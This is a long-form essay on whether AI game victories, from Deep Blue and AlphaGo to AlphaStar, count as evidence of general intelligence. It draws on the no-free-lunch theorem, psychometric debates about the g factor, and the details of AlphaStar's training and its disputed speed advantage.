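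Suppose a StarCraft player's scout has time to visit two of three places, A, B and C, each of which may contain a hidden enemy base. There are eight possible arrangements. Visiting A and B fails only when both are empty, which is true of two arrangements, since C may or may not have a base. Visiting any other pair also fails in two, so every plan finds a base in six of the eight arrangements. What the scout finds also doesn't help predict whether the unvisited place has a base. If it finds bases at A and B, two arrangements remain, one with a base at C and one without, and any rule for guessing is right in exactly half of such cases.

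Real opponents favor some of the eight arrangements over others. Suppose that each opponent builds exactly one hidden base, and that half build it at B, a quarter at A and a quarter at C. Visiting A and then B succeeds 75% of the time, while visiting A and then C succeeds 50%. The theorem is still correct, but it concerns an average over all eight arrangements, most of which never occur in this example.

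Wolpert and Macready say that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on, which is why ordinary search methods work in practice. Their "no free lunch" theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but it allows one that is good at nearly all the problems anyone will ever have.

Whether real problems have enough in common for one method to exploit is a factual question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems do, because real data are unusually simple. A random string of bits has less than a one in 500,000 chance of being compressible by 20 bits or more, whereas real data sets compress easily. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over random noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

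Goldblum and colleagues then looked for a matching preference in neural networks. They gave image-recognition networks tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, with each number in place of a pixel. The tables had nothing like the spatial layout of a picture, but the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on their errors with new data. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. Untrained language models with random settings had a similar preference.

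These results are good evidence against the claim, often inferred from the theorem, that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. They are weaker evidence that one learner can cover everything people do, since learning from tables and pictures is very different from bluffing an opponent or looking after a child. Simplicity in this sense is also such a broad property that two tasks can share it without any skill being useful for both.

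The theorem also has an exception for self-play. When agents practise together to produce a champion that will then face new opponents, some training methods are better than others even on average over all possible problems. The usual claim that no method beats any other is therefore wrong for this kind of training. But AlphaStar was trained to win one particular game, so the exception doesn't show that its skills transfer.

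Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from an algorithm's results on a few problems, and the warning applies to games. Unless other tasks share the features of StarCraft that a method exploits, a win at StarCraft is no evidence that the method will work on them. The win is also no evidence that other tasks share those features.

### Separate abilities

LeCun compares human abilities with everything a machine might conceivably do, whereas psychologists compare people with one another and disagree about why scores on different mental tests correlate.

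Louis Thurstone, an American pioneer of factor analysis (the statistical method behind the g factor), thought that Spearman's single factor combined several distinct abilities. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938) he analysed students' scores on more than fifty tests and identified seven, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability, memory and reasoning. Part of the disagreement was about method, because the same table of correlations can be summarised, mathematically, equally well by a large general factor with several small ones or by several factors of moderate size. But when Thurstone and Thelma Thurstone studied schoolchildren a few years later, the supposedly separate abilities correlated with one another, and factor analysis of those correlations again produced a general factor.

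Howard Gardner went further in *Frames of Mind* (1983), which proposed seven separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence. He relied less on test scores than on cases such as brain injuries that destroy one ability but spare another, or prodigies who excel in a single field. Visser, Ashton and Vernon tested the theory in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences, including one that Gardner had added later. Scores on the language, logic and spatial tests shared a substantial common factor, while scores on the bodily and musical tests were less closely related to it. Gardner objected that such tests rely too heavily on language and logic.

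A person with a brain injury can lose one ability and keep another, even if the two abilities are correlated across the population. Similarly, a person can lose a leg without losing an arm, even though people with long legs tend to have long arms. If mental abilities were unrelated, psychologists would not keep finding correlations between them.

### Correlations without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted that scores on different mental tests are correlated, but showed that a general ability isn't needed to explain the correlations. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) and later work, he treated the mind as a large pool of small, independent elements. Each test uses some of these elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in them.

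Suppose there are 100 elements and each test uses 50, chosen at random. Two tests will share 25 elements on average. If each element has a variance of 1 between people, each test score has a variance of 50. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so with 25 shared elements the covariance is 25 and the correlation is 25/√(50 × 50), or 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but for the great majority of pairs of tests the correlation will be between 0.4 and 0.6. Nobody in this model has any general ability, since being strong in one element makes a person no more likely to be strong in another.

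More generally, if two tests use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). A single general ability that influenced the two scores with strengths √p₁ and √p₂ would produce the same correlation. When every test uses a third of the pool, the correlations are about 1/3, which is enough to produce a g factor of the size that psychologists usually find. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn concluded in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009) that test correlations alone are not enough to decide between Thomson's model and Spearman's.

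The model is weak because nobody has identified the elements, which makes it easy to fit to any result. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, pointed out that repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards seem to use nearly the same elements, yet the two tasks correlate only modestly. Random sampling from a pool therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed another in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. In their mutualism model, abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands explanations better and so learns to reason faster, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Growth stops when

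x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

where x_i is the final level of ability i, K_i is the level it would have reached by itself, and M_ij is the amount of help it gets from each other ability j. Take two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.2. A child whose separate limits are 100 and 50 ends up at about 115 and 73, so the weaker ability has gained more from the stronger one than it has given back. If the separate limits are uncorrelated and equally variable across children, the final abilities correlate at about 0.38.

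Kievit and colleagues (2017) found some support for mutualism in *Mutualistic Coupling between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*. They tested 785 adolescents and young adults twice, and those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Something else, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both gains. The simplest version of mutualism also implies that correlations between abilities strengthen as children grow, but Gignac (2014) did not find this trend in *Dynamic Mutualism versus g Factor Theory*.

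"Process Overlap Theory" (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) argues that scores on different tests correlate because the same mental processes limit performance on many of them. Most tests require a specific skill, such as rotating a shape in the mind, as well as broadly useful processes for holding information in mind and controlling attention. A failure in either leads to a wrong answer. Suppose someone keeps a puzzle's rules in mind 50% of the time and rotates the shape correctly 90% of the time. They will solve 45% of such puzzles, and perfect rotation would only raise this to 50%. The same poor memory would also lower their score on verbal puzzles.

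One objection is that these widely shared processes are general intelligence under another name. Kovacs and Conway answer that there are several such processes, that different tests use different combinations of them, and that no single process has to be present in every test. On their account, g is an index, like a consumer price index, which summarises many prices without causing any of them. This differs in substance from Spearman's view, but it still allows a few processes to be far more widely useful than the rest.

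### The predictive success of g

Defenders of g point out that it predicts important outcomes. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor in test scores at age 11 and a general factor in national exam results at 16. Ree and Earles (1991), in *Predicting Training Success*, studied US Air Force recruits in many technical courses and found that scores for more specific abilities added little to what g predicted. The relation to performance at work is weaker and less certain. Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 estimate of the correlation was 0.51, but Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022 after concluding that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data.

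This record is strong evidence against the view that mental abilities are unrelated, but not against Thomson's theory. Suppose that a job, like each of the tests, uses 50 of the 100 elements. One test would then correlate at 0.5 with job performance, and the total of ten tests at about 0.67, because the total covers the pool more evenly. The total would be an excellent predictor even though there was no general ability for it to measure.

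### Breadth without a single cause

Thomson, van der Maas and colleagues, and Kovacs and Conway all accept that some people do well across many tasks, but deny that a single thing explains why. LeCun accepts that people can learn an impressive range of things and objects only to calling that range general. To deny breadth altogether, one would have to follow Gardner in treating abilities as separate and ignore the correlations between them, or assume that all problems are equally likely in the real world, as in the no-free-lunch average.

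The consequences for games depend on which version of the argument one accepts. LeCun's version defeats the system claim only if "generally intelligent" means "able to learn anything at all", which no one needs to claim for a StarCraft program. It does not defeat the claim that a program has roughly the breadth of a person, the method claim or the progress claim, though one may prefer to put SAI in place of AGI. Kelly's version does not affect the method claim but complicates the other two. A program would have a profile of abilities instead of a single level of intelligence. The field could also advance on one dimension and not on another, so there would be no single distance to AGI that a win could shorten.

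If every conceivable problem were equally likely, the no-free-lunch theorem would defeat the method claim, but there would also be no reason to expect any learning to work. If the world is structured, all three claims survive the theorem, though the method claim needs evidence about how similar other tasks are to the game. If intelligences were fully separate, of the kind Gardner proposed, the system claim would fail because winning a game would be evidence of only one of them. A method could still produce the others one at a time, and progress would mean adding more of these separate intelligences.

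The rival explanations of g do not refute any of the three claims, but they weaken the inference from a win to the system claim. On these explanations, one test predicts another in people because people draw on much the same pool of elements, have developed several skills side by side, or face the same bottlenecks. A program that had mastered all 50 elements that people use in StarCraft would have about half of what another task required. But it might have won with elements that people lack, such as very fast and precise control, and then a correlation measured in humans would not help predict what else it could do. Researchers would have to test AI models to find out whether their scores on different tasks also correlate.

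Mutualism also implies that AlphaStar was unlikely to have general ability, because its networks trained on one game and had no other skills that could help them learn StarCraft or benefit from what they learned. A better test would train one system on many kinds of task together and check whether improvement at each made the others quicker to learn.

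## What victories from chess to Go were expected to show

A win is strong evidence of general intelligence only if a narrow program would probably have lost. For much of the twentieth century, prominent researchers believed that a narrow program would probably lose at chess, and several wrote down what they expected a champion program to show.

### Early expectations for chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how the new electronic computers could play the game. He thought a chess machine might have no practical importance, but hoped it would act as a "wedge" for attacking other problems. He thought machines that could route telephone calls, translate languages and orchestrate melodies were possible in the immediate future. He was more careful about intelligence. He argued that because people generally believed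 skilful chess required thinking, a successful program would force them either to admit "the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow their concept of thinking.

Shannon estimated that chess has 10^120 possible lines of play, too many for a computer to play perfectly by checking them all. He proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring each resulting position. A queen counts as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for factors such as how many moves each side has available. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program with the lowest score. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

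Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their program used rules of thumb, as a human player does, to choose the few moves it considered. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

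The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the clearest prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs that could beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). If he had been right, a narrow program would have had almost no chance of becoming champion, and a win would have been nearly conclusive evidence for the system claim.

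### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue won its May 1997 match against Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It looked ahead and scored positions, as Shannon had proposed, but much faster. One reason was alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that reaches the same answer as a full search. In Shannon's example, once the program knows that the first move guarantees +1, it can reject the second move as soon as it finds a reply that leads to −7, without looking at the other replies. According to the Computer History Museum, pruning can reduce the effective number of choices at each turn from 38 to six, or sometimes three.

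The other reason was special hardware. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes 480 chips designed only for chess, with circuits that generated moves and scored positions. The scores depended on about 8,000 features of a position, and the team set most of the weights by hand. Together, the chips could examine up to 200 million positions a second.

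In the second of the two essays in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata credit most of Deep Blue's improvement since its 1996 loss to Kasparov to chess knowledge, such as when a particular arrangement of pawns makes a bishop more valuable. They point out that the machine was only twice as fast as the 1996 version. With four or five choices at each turn, doubling the speed lets a program look ahead at most half of one player's move further, yet grandmasters who watched the match saw a qualitative change in its play. The Computer History Museum, however, says that Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from twenty years earlier and won mainly by being faster. Both accounts could be right, since they compare Deep Blue with different predecessors.

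Neither explanation gives a reason to expect skill outside chess. Knowing when a bishop is valuable does not help with scheduling trains, and Deep Blue had not learned the bishop's value for itself, so it had no way of learning about trains either. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, noted that the program could not even determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, calls it unintelligent because it was so narrow that it couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up.

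Chess search techniques were more widely useful than Deep Blue itself. A 1970s program called Chess 4.5 established iterative deepening, in which a program searches to a small depth and then repeatedly goes deeper, and programmers have since used the technique for puzzles and planning. The Computer History Museum also mentions route-finding in navigation apps, but the method it describes came from a robot project rather than chess. Most of the machines on Shannon's list likewise owed little to chess programs. Simon and Munakata expected AI methods in general, not just Deep Blue's, to bring advances in areas such as weather forecasting and medical diagnosis. They also recommended letting systems like Deep Blue learn from published games and from their own analyses, which is how the next champion programs became strong.

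### Hofstadter and McCarthy on chess

Hofstadter gave up his prediction before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996, after the earlier version had taken one game from Kasparov, he told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought," but said he now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that one could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He no longer put chess on the same level as music and literature. The Spokesman-Review reprinted the Times story as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

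McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In his view, refusing to call what Deep Blue does thinking makes no more sense than refusing to call what a plane does flying because its wings stay still. Hofstadter and McDermott agreed that the machine had got its result in an unusual way, but disagreed over whether to call it thinking. Their disagreement has no bearing on generality, because even if Deep Blue does think about chess, that doesn't enable it to do anything else.

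John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought researchers had misused chess. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) takes up Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly and says that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred the flies for racing. They would have learned a little science, but mainly they would have had "very fast fruit flies". Programmers had stopped trying to make programs select promising moves, or reject a move because a similar one had already failed, since faster computers could check everything. Programs also did not divide the board into regions and analyse each separately, as people do. McCarthy expected that on a board of 8 by 32 squares, people would play almost as well as before, but programs would face too many moves to look far ahead.

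According to the Computer History Museum, McCarthy once thought chess a central problem of AI and criticised it after Deep Blue. But his complaints began well before Kasparov lost. In a draft, McCarthy (1989) wrote that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like a sport and a business. He still thought chess could be useful for research if tournaments strictly limited computing power. He also wrote that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", as quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*.

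### From TD-Gammon to MuZero

Another IBM program had already learned to score positions for itself. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, first developed in 1992, played backgammon against itself to train a neural network that estimated each side's chance of winning. If the network gave White a 60% chance in one position and 70% a turn later, training moved the first estimate up towards the second. The last estimate in each game moved towards the actual result. Tesauro reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that after 1.5 million training games, the program lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by one point.

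For years, researchers who tried similar self-play methods on chess and Go had much less success. In *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair trained a fairly good backgammon player with a much cruder kind of trial and error than TD-Gammon's. They suspected that backgammon was unusually well suited to self-play, partly because the dice keep taking players into new positions.

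Go was especially difficult because nobody could write a good formula for scoring its positions. Plaat recalls that programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. David Silver and colleagues had described the program that January in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. One network learned to suggest moves by training on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved through self-play. Another learned to estimate who would win. The program used both to decide which lines of play to explore. In an earlier match, it had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

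McCarthy predicted in *AI as Sport* that a Go program would have to be selective about moves, and AlphaGo was. But he also said that dividing the board into regions was "absolutely necessary", and nobody programmed AlphaGo to do that. Its neural networks may have learned something similar, since their first layers process small areas of the board. Even so, AlphaGo's designers did not have to work out how to divide the board, as McCarthy thought they would.

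AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without any human games. A single network suggested moves and estimated the winner, and a search used those suggestions to find better moves. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the better moves directly, which improved the next search. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver et al., 2018) described AlphaZero, which used nearly the same procedure for all three games. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* reports that AlphaZero became the best chess player in the world in four hours and mastered shogi, or Japanese chess, in two. Training used thousands of specialised processors, and the full run for chess included 44 million games. Once trained, AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for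 Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program.

AlphaZero is much better evidence for the method claim than Deep Blue, because its designers did not have to work out how to play each game well. It is no better for the system claim, because they trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi, a related game. Kasparov, in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, suggested that others might duplicate the approach in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". AlphaZero could generate as much knowledge as it needed because it had the exact rules of each game and could use them to simulate moves.

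MuZero removed part of this requirement. Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) that it matched or exceeded AlphaZero at the board games without using the games' rules to look ahead. MuZero turned what it observed into an internal summary, learned to predict how that summary would change after each action, and planned with those predictions. It had to predict only what mattered for choosing a move, not the whole board or screen. The same method set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games.

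But MuZero still practised in a simulator that enforced the rules, and it received a list of the legal moves for its current position. It played about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, more than ten years' worth at normal speed. Even then, it scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. Again, the researchers trained a new copy for each of the 57 games, so every result came from a system specialised in one game.

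### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether one AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they call "foom". Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, accepts that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to expect that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on components made by many companies. AlphaGo Zero, built by a single laboratory, had a simpler design than earlier versions and became stronger without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing every human. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program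 can practise against itself, but pointed out that people had still taken centuries to learn to play it well.

Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and he had never said there would be no more. Software that does many things usually combines many tools, and most of the work is in managing the combination. Hanson expected human-level AI to be like this too, so he thought one new tool was little evidence either way. He thought the complexity of broadly capable systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

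Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was defending the system claim. They disagreed about how many more advances AGI would need and whether those advances would be simple. Hanson's view allowed for occasional powerful tools, so AlphaGo Zero was at most modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view over his. One participant in the discussion, who found Hanson more convincing, said they would change their mind only after a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated.

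Large language models have since provided much of that record. A single network can translate, write software and answer questions about law, and its basic design can be described in a few pages. Yudkowsky later said he had been surprised by how little complexity was needed. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while AlphaGo Zero learned without such accumulated knowledge. The evidence therefore favours Yudkowsky's view that a simple design can produce broad ability, but also Hanson's view that inheriting what people already know matters a great deal.

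### The AI effect

When a program masters a task, people often decide that the task did not require intelligence after all. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this pattern, now known as the AI effect, an "odd paradox" of AI research. Some say that critics redefine intelligence after each success so that no machine can ever qualify.

The usual reply is that the critics have learned something about the task. Hofstadter had believed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion, though it could not talk about poetry. Hofstadter was right to give up his belief about chess, because keeping it would have meant crediting Deep Blue with abilities it did not have. He could keep the same idea of general intelligence and change only his estimate of how likely a narrow program was to win.

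The charge of moving the goalposts also fails against McDermott, whose standard was breadth, and against McCarthy, who had made his complaint eight years before the match. The philosopher John Searle didn't move the goalposts either. In the 1996 story, he called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything, and said that it was "not like football or war". StarCraft is much more like war, but neither it nor any other game could have met his standard, because he also required consciousness.

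The charge is fairer against people who deny that Deep Blue is intelligent merely because they can see how it works. McDermott argues that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into unintelligent steps. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. We call this insight because the right position seems to "just occur" to the player. If a computer did the same, we would see it going through the list and call the search blind. If understanding a process were enough to disqualify it, people would stop being intelligent once scientists fully explained the brain.

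People can also fairly object when someone chooses a harder game after every win without saying what success would show. In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. Twenty years later, AlphaGo mastered Go but could not have filled in a tax form. People who had thought that chess or Go required general intelligence had made the same mistake. Moravec's account of why chess was easy for machines offers one explanation for it. By the time AlphaStar appeared, this record was a reason to doubt that StarCraft required general intelligence.

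### Uses beyond games

Later work has largely supported Kasparov's condition. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used a version of AlphaZero to look for faster ways of multiplying tables of numbers, treating the search as a single-player game. For one kind of four-by-four table, it found a method that needed 47 multiplications, down from the previous best of 49. In 2024 AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's approach with a language model and solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases, a computer could check every answer exactly, so the program could practise without a person judging its work.

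Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any worked examples of reasoning at that stage. The training algorithm is closer to one tested earlier on Atari games and simulated robots than to AlphaZero's. DeepSeek also tried an AlphaZero-style tree search but could not get it to work well. A text can continue in vastly more ways than the few dozen legal moves in a chess position, and the company found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning.

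This is good evidence that trial-and-error learning also works outside games, but weaker evidence for the whole method that won at Go. AlphaGo Zero started with random play, whereas DeepSeek's model had already learned from trillions of words and word fragments. It could therefore sometimes solve a problem before reinforcement learning began, which gave the training something to reward. AlphaGo Zero also got its opponents and training data from self-play, while the developers of a language model have to find or create suitable problems and a reliable way to mark the answers, which is fairly easy for arithmetic and much harder for medical advice.

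## AlphaStar: how it mastered StarCraft and what its play revealed

Like DeepSeek's language model, and unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar learned from people before it learned from rewards. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each stage added, so we can consider separately what each stage's contribution is evidence of.

### Copying human players

AlphaStar's network takes in an overview map and a list of units with their attributes. With each order, it also outputs how long to wait before its next observation of the game.

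Training started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At each step, the network received what the player had seen so far and gave a probability for every possible next action. Training raised the probability of the action the player chose. Vinyals and colleagues then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, about the top 0.1%. They also gave it a summary of the strategy in each game, including the player's first 20 buildings and units. They could make the same network open the game in different ways by changing this summary.

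Imitation of human games alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players on Battle.net, the game's official server. The program had learned as a language model does, by predicting what a person would do next, and had never received a reward for winning.

### Reinforcement learning and the league

In the second stage, agents played one another and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each agent also learned to estimate who would win. When a game went better than the estimate, training made the actions that led there more likely. This signal is noisy when a game contains thousands of actions, so during training (never in a real match) the estimate used what both players saw. In a test against fixed opponents, this extra information raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%.

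New strategies in StarCraft are hard to find by trial and error. If an agent that fights well with ground units builds aircraft and handles them badly, it loses more often, and training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to get thousands of steps right before aircraft helped it win. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept using the human games. They rewarded agents for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human game, and penalised them for straying from what the imitation network would have done.

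Self-play has a different problem, which DeepMind compares to an agent chasing its tail. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock will learn to switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, without getting any better. The usual remedy is to have the agent play against frozen copies of all its earlier versions, but most of those games are wasted on opponents it already beats. AlphaStar's training chose harder opponents more often. If an agent beats an old opponent with probability x, its chance of meeting that opponent again was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number chosen by the designers. With p = 2, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

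The league also included agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. A "main exploiter" played only against the main agents, the ones meant for human opponents. Once it beat them in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the league kept a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network so that it would look for another weakness. "League exploiters" searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter needed only a single trick to expose a weakness in the main agent, so it did not have to be a good all-round player.

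The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, with a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. It produced almost 900 frozen players. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, which means the main agents had mostly stopped cycling between strategies.

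### What each part contributed

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system to see how much worse it gets. AlphaStar's ablations used one map, with Protoss playing Protoss, and much shorter training. The ratings below come from games against other programs, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above it.

| Training | Rating |
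|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| Adding the penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| Adding the human strategy summaries | 1,540 |
| Adding main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Adding league exploiters | 1,824 |

The agent that learned without human data was worse than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Starting from the imitation network helped enormously, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points unless the researchers also made the agent stay close to human play. The human games gave AlphaStar its first skills and kept it trying sensible things while it learned. These runs took about a twentieth as many steps as the full training, so an agent without human data might eventually have done better, though DeepMind doubted it.

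Exploiters added 284 rating points. Without them, the mixed method had the best rating, 1,540, and ordinary self-play came close at 1,519, but the self-play agents forgot more. On average over training, they won 46% of games against the past version they did worst against, compared with 71% for agents trained with the mixed method.

### The first matches and the argument about speed

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional Zerg player who had to play Protoss. A week later it won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, and MaNa beat a modified version in a live game the same day. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, counted one human win in eleven games.

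DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, fewer than MaNa's 390 or TLO's 678, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Many StarCraft players disagreed. DeepMind soon added that TLO's keyboard habits had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either man's.

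*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), a study for the research group AI Impacts, looked at what the players were doing when they were fastest. The human player MaNa had the higher peak in his second game against AlphaStar, at 615 actions per minute over five seconds to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game by flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved very little. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while it moved units individually, picked off weak targets and lifted enemy units off the ground.

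Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Excluding wasted clicks and orders to buildings, he could not confidently say that anyone had passed 450 in combat. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa says he is no expert at the game and had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a fight. His conclusion that speed substantially influenced the match is still convincing because the gap is so large.

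A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* replied that people can click fast enough to control individual units but don't because they can't work out the right orders in time. If so, AlphaStar's advantage was thinking faster about a narrow task rather than clicking faster. Korzekwa points out that simple programs had for years controlled dozens of units at once, better than any human could, and still lost to good players.

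The December version could also see everything its units saw without moving the game's camera, whereas a human sees one screenful at a time. The version that lost to MaNa in January had to move the camera. MaNa harassed it repeatedly and found that it mishandled its units in response. Korzekwa mainly blames the camera and the shorter training (seven days instead of fourteen), but thinks the earlier agents may have had the same weakness. In December, TLO and MaNa faced a different agent in every game, so neither could find a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next.

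### The Grandmaster rating

For the tests on Battle.net in the summer of 2019, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it use a camera view. TLO, who had joined the project and became an author of the research paper, said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, slightly more than the 165 for human players, but its maximum was 587, compared with 1,814 for humans. It still had some small advantages, such as being able to select units anywhere on the map.

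An ablation suggests that the later AlphaStar did not depend on great speed to beat other programs. Halving the limit on its actions barely changed its rating (1,536 instead of 1,540), though cutting the limit to a quarter or less lowered the rating substantially. Removing the limit also lowered it, to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent with unlimited speed spends its training perfecting fights when it could be learning a wider range of strategies. The ablation doesn't settle how much speed mattered in December, because extra speed may be worth much more against people, who cannot match it.

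The final agents each played 30 games under anonymous accounts. The Protoss agent won 25 and reached a rating of 6,275, while the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each and reached 6,048 and 5,835. All three ratings were in the Grandmaster league. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of the 90,000 players in Europe, or roughly the top 135.

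Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's last 200 games and got a rating of 6,334. The method gives a player's chance of winning as Φ(d/568), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, AlphaStar's Protoss agent would have won about 46% of games against TLO and its Zerg agent about 19%. Those would have been respectable results against a professional, but they are far from AlphaStar's 5–0 win over him the previous December, when it had fewer restrictions and TLO was not playing his usual race.

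AlphaStar also had an advantage on the server because opponents usually played it only once and didn't know what it was. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. After watching the later version, MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### The experience gap

DeepMind reported that each agent in the version of AlphaStar that beat MaNa trained on up to 200 years of play. At ten minutes a game, 200 years is about 10 million games.

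A professional who practised 7.5 hours a day, six days a week, for ten years would accumulate 23,400 hours. The agent's two hundred years of continuous play amount to about 1,753,000 hours, roughly 75 times as much.

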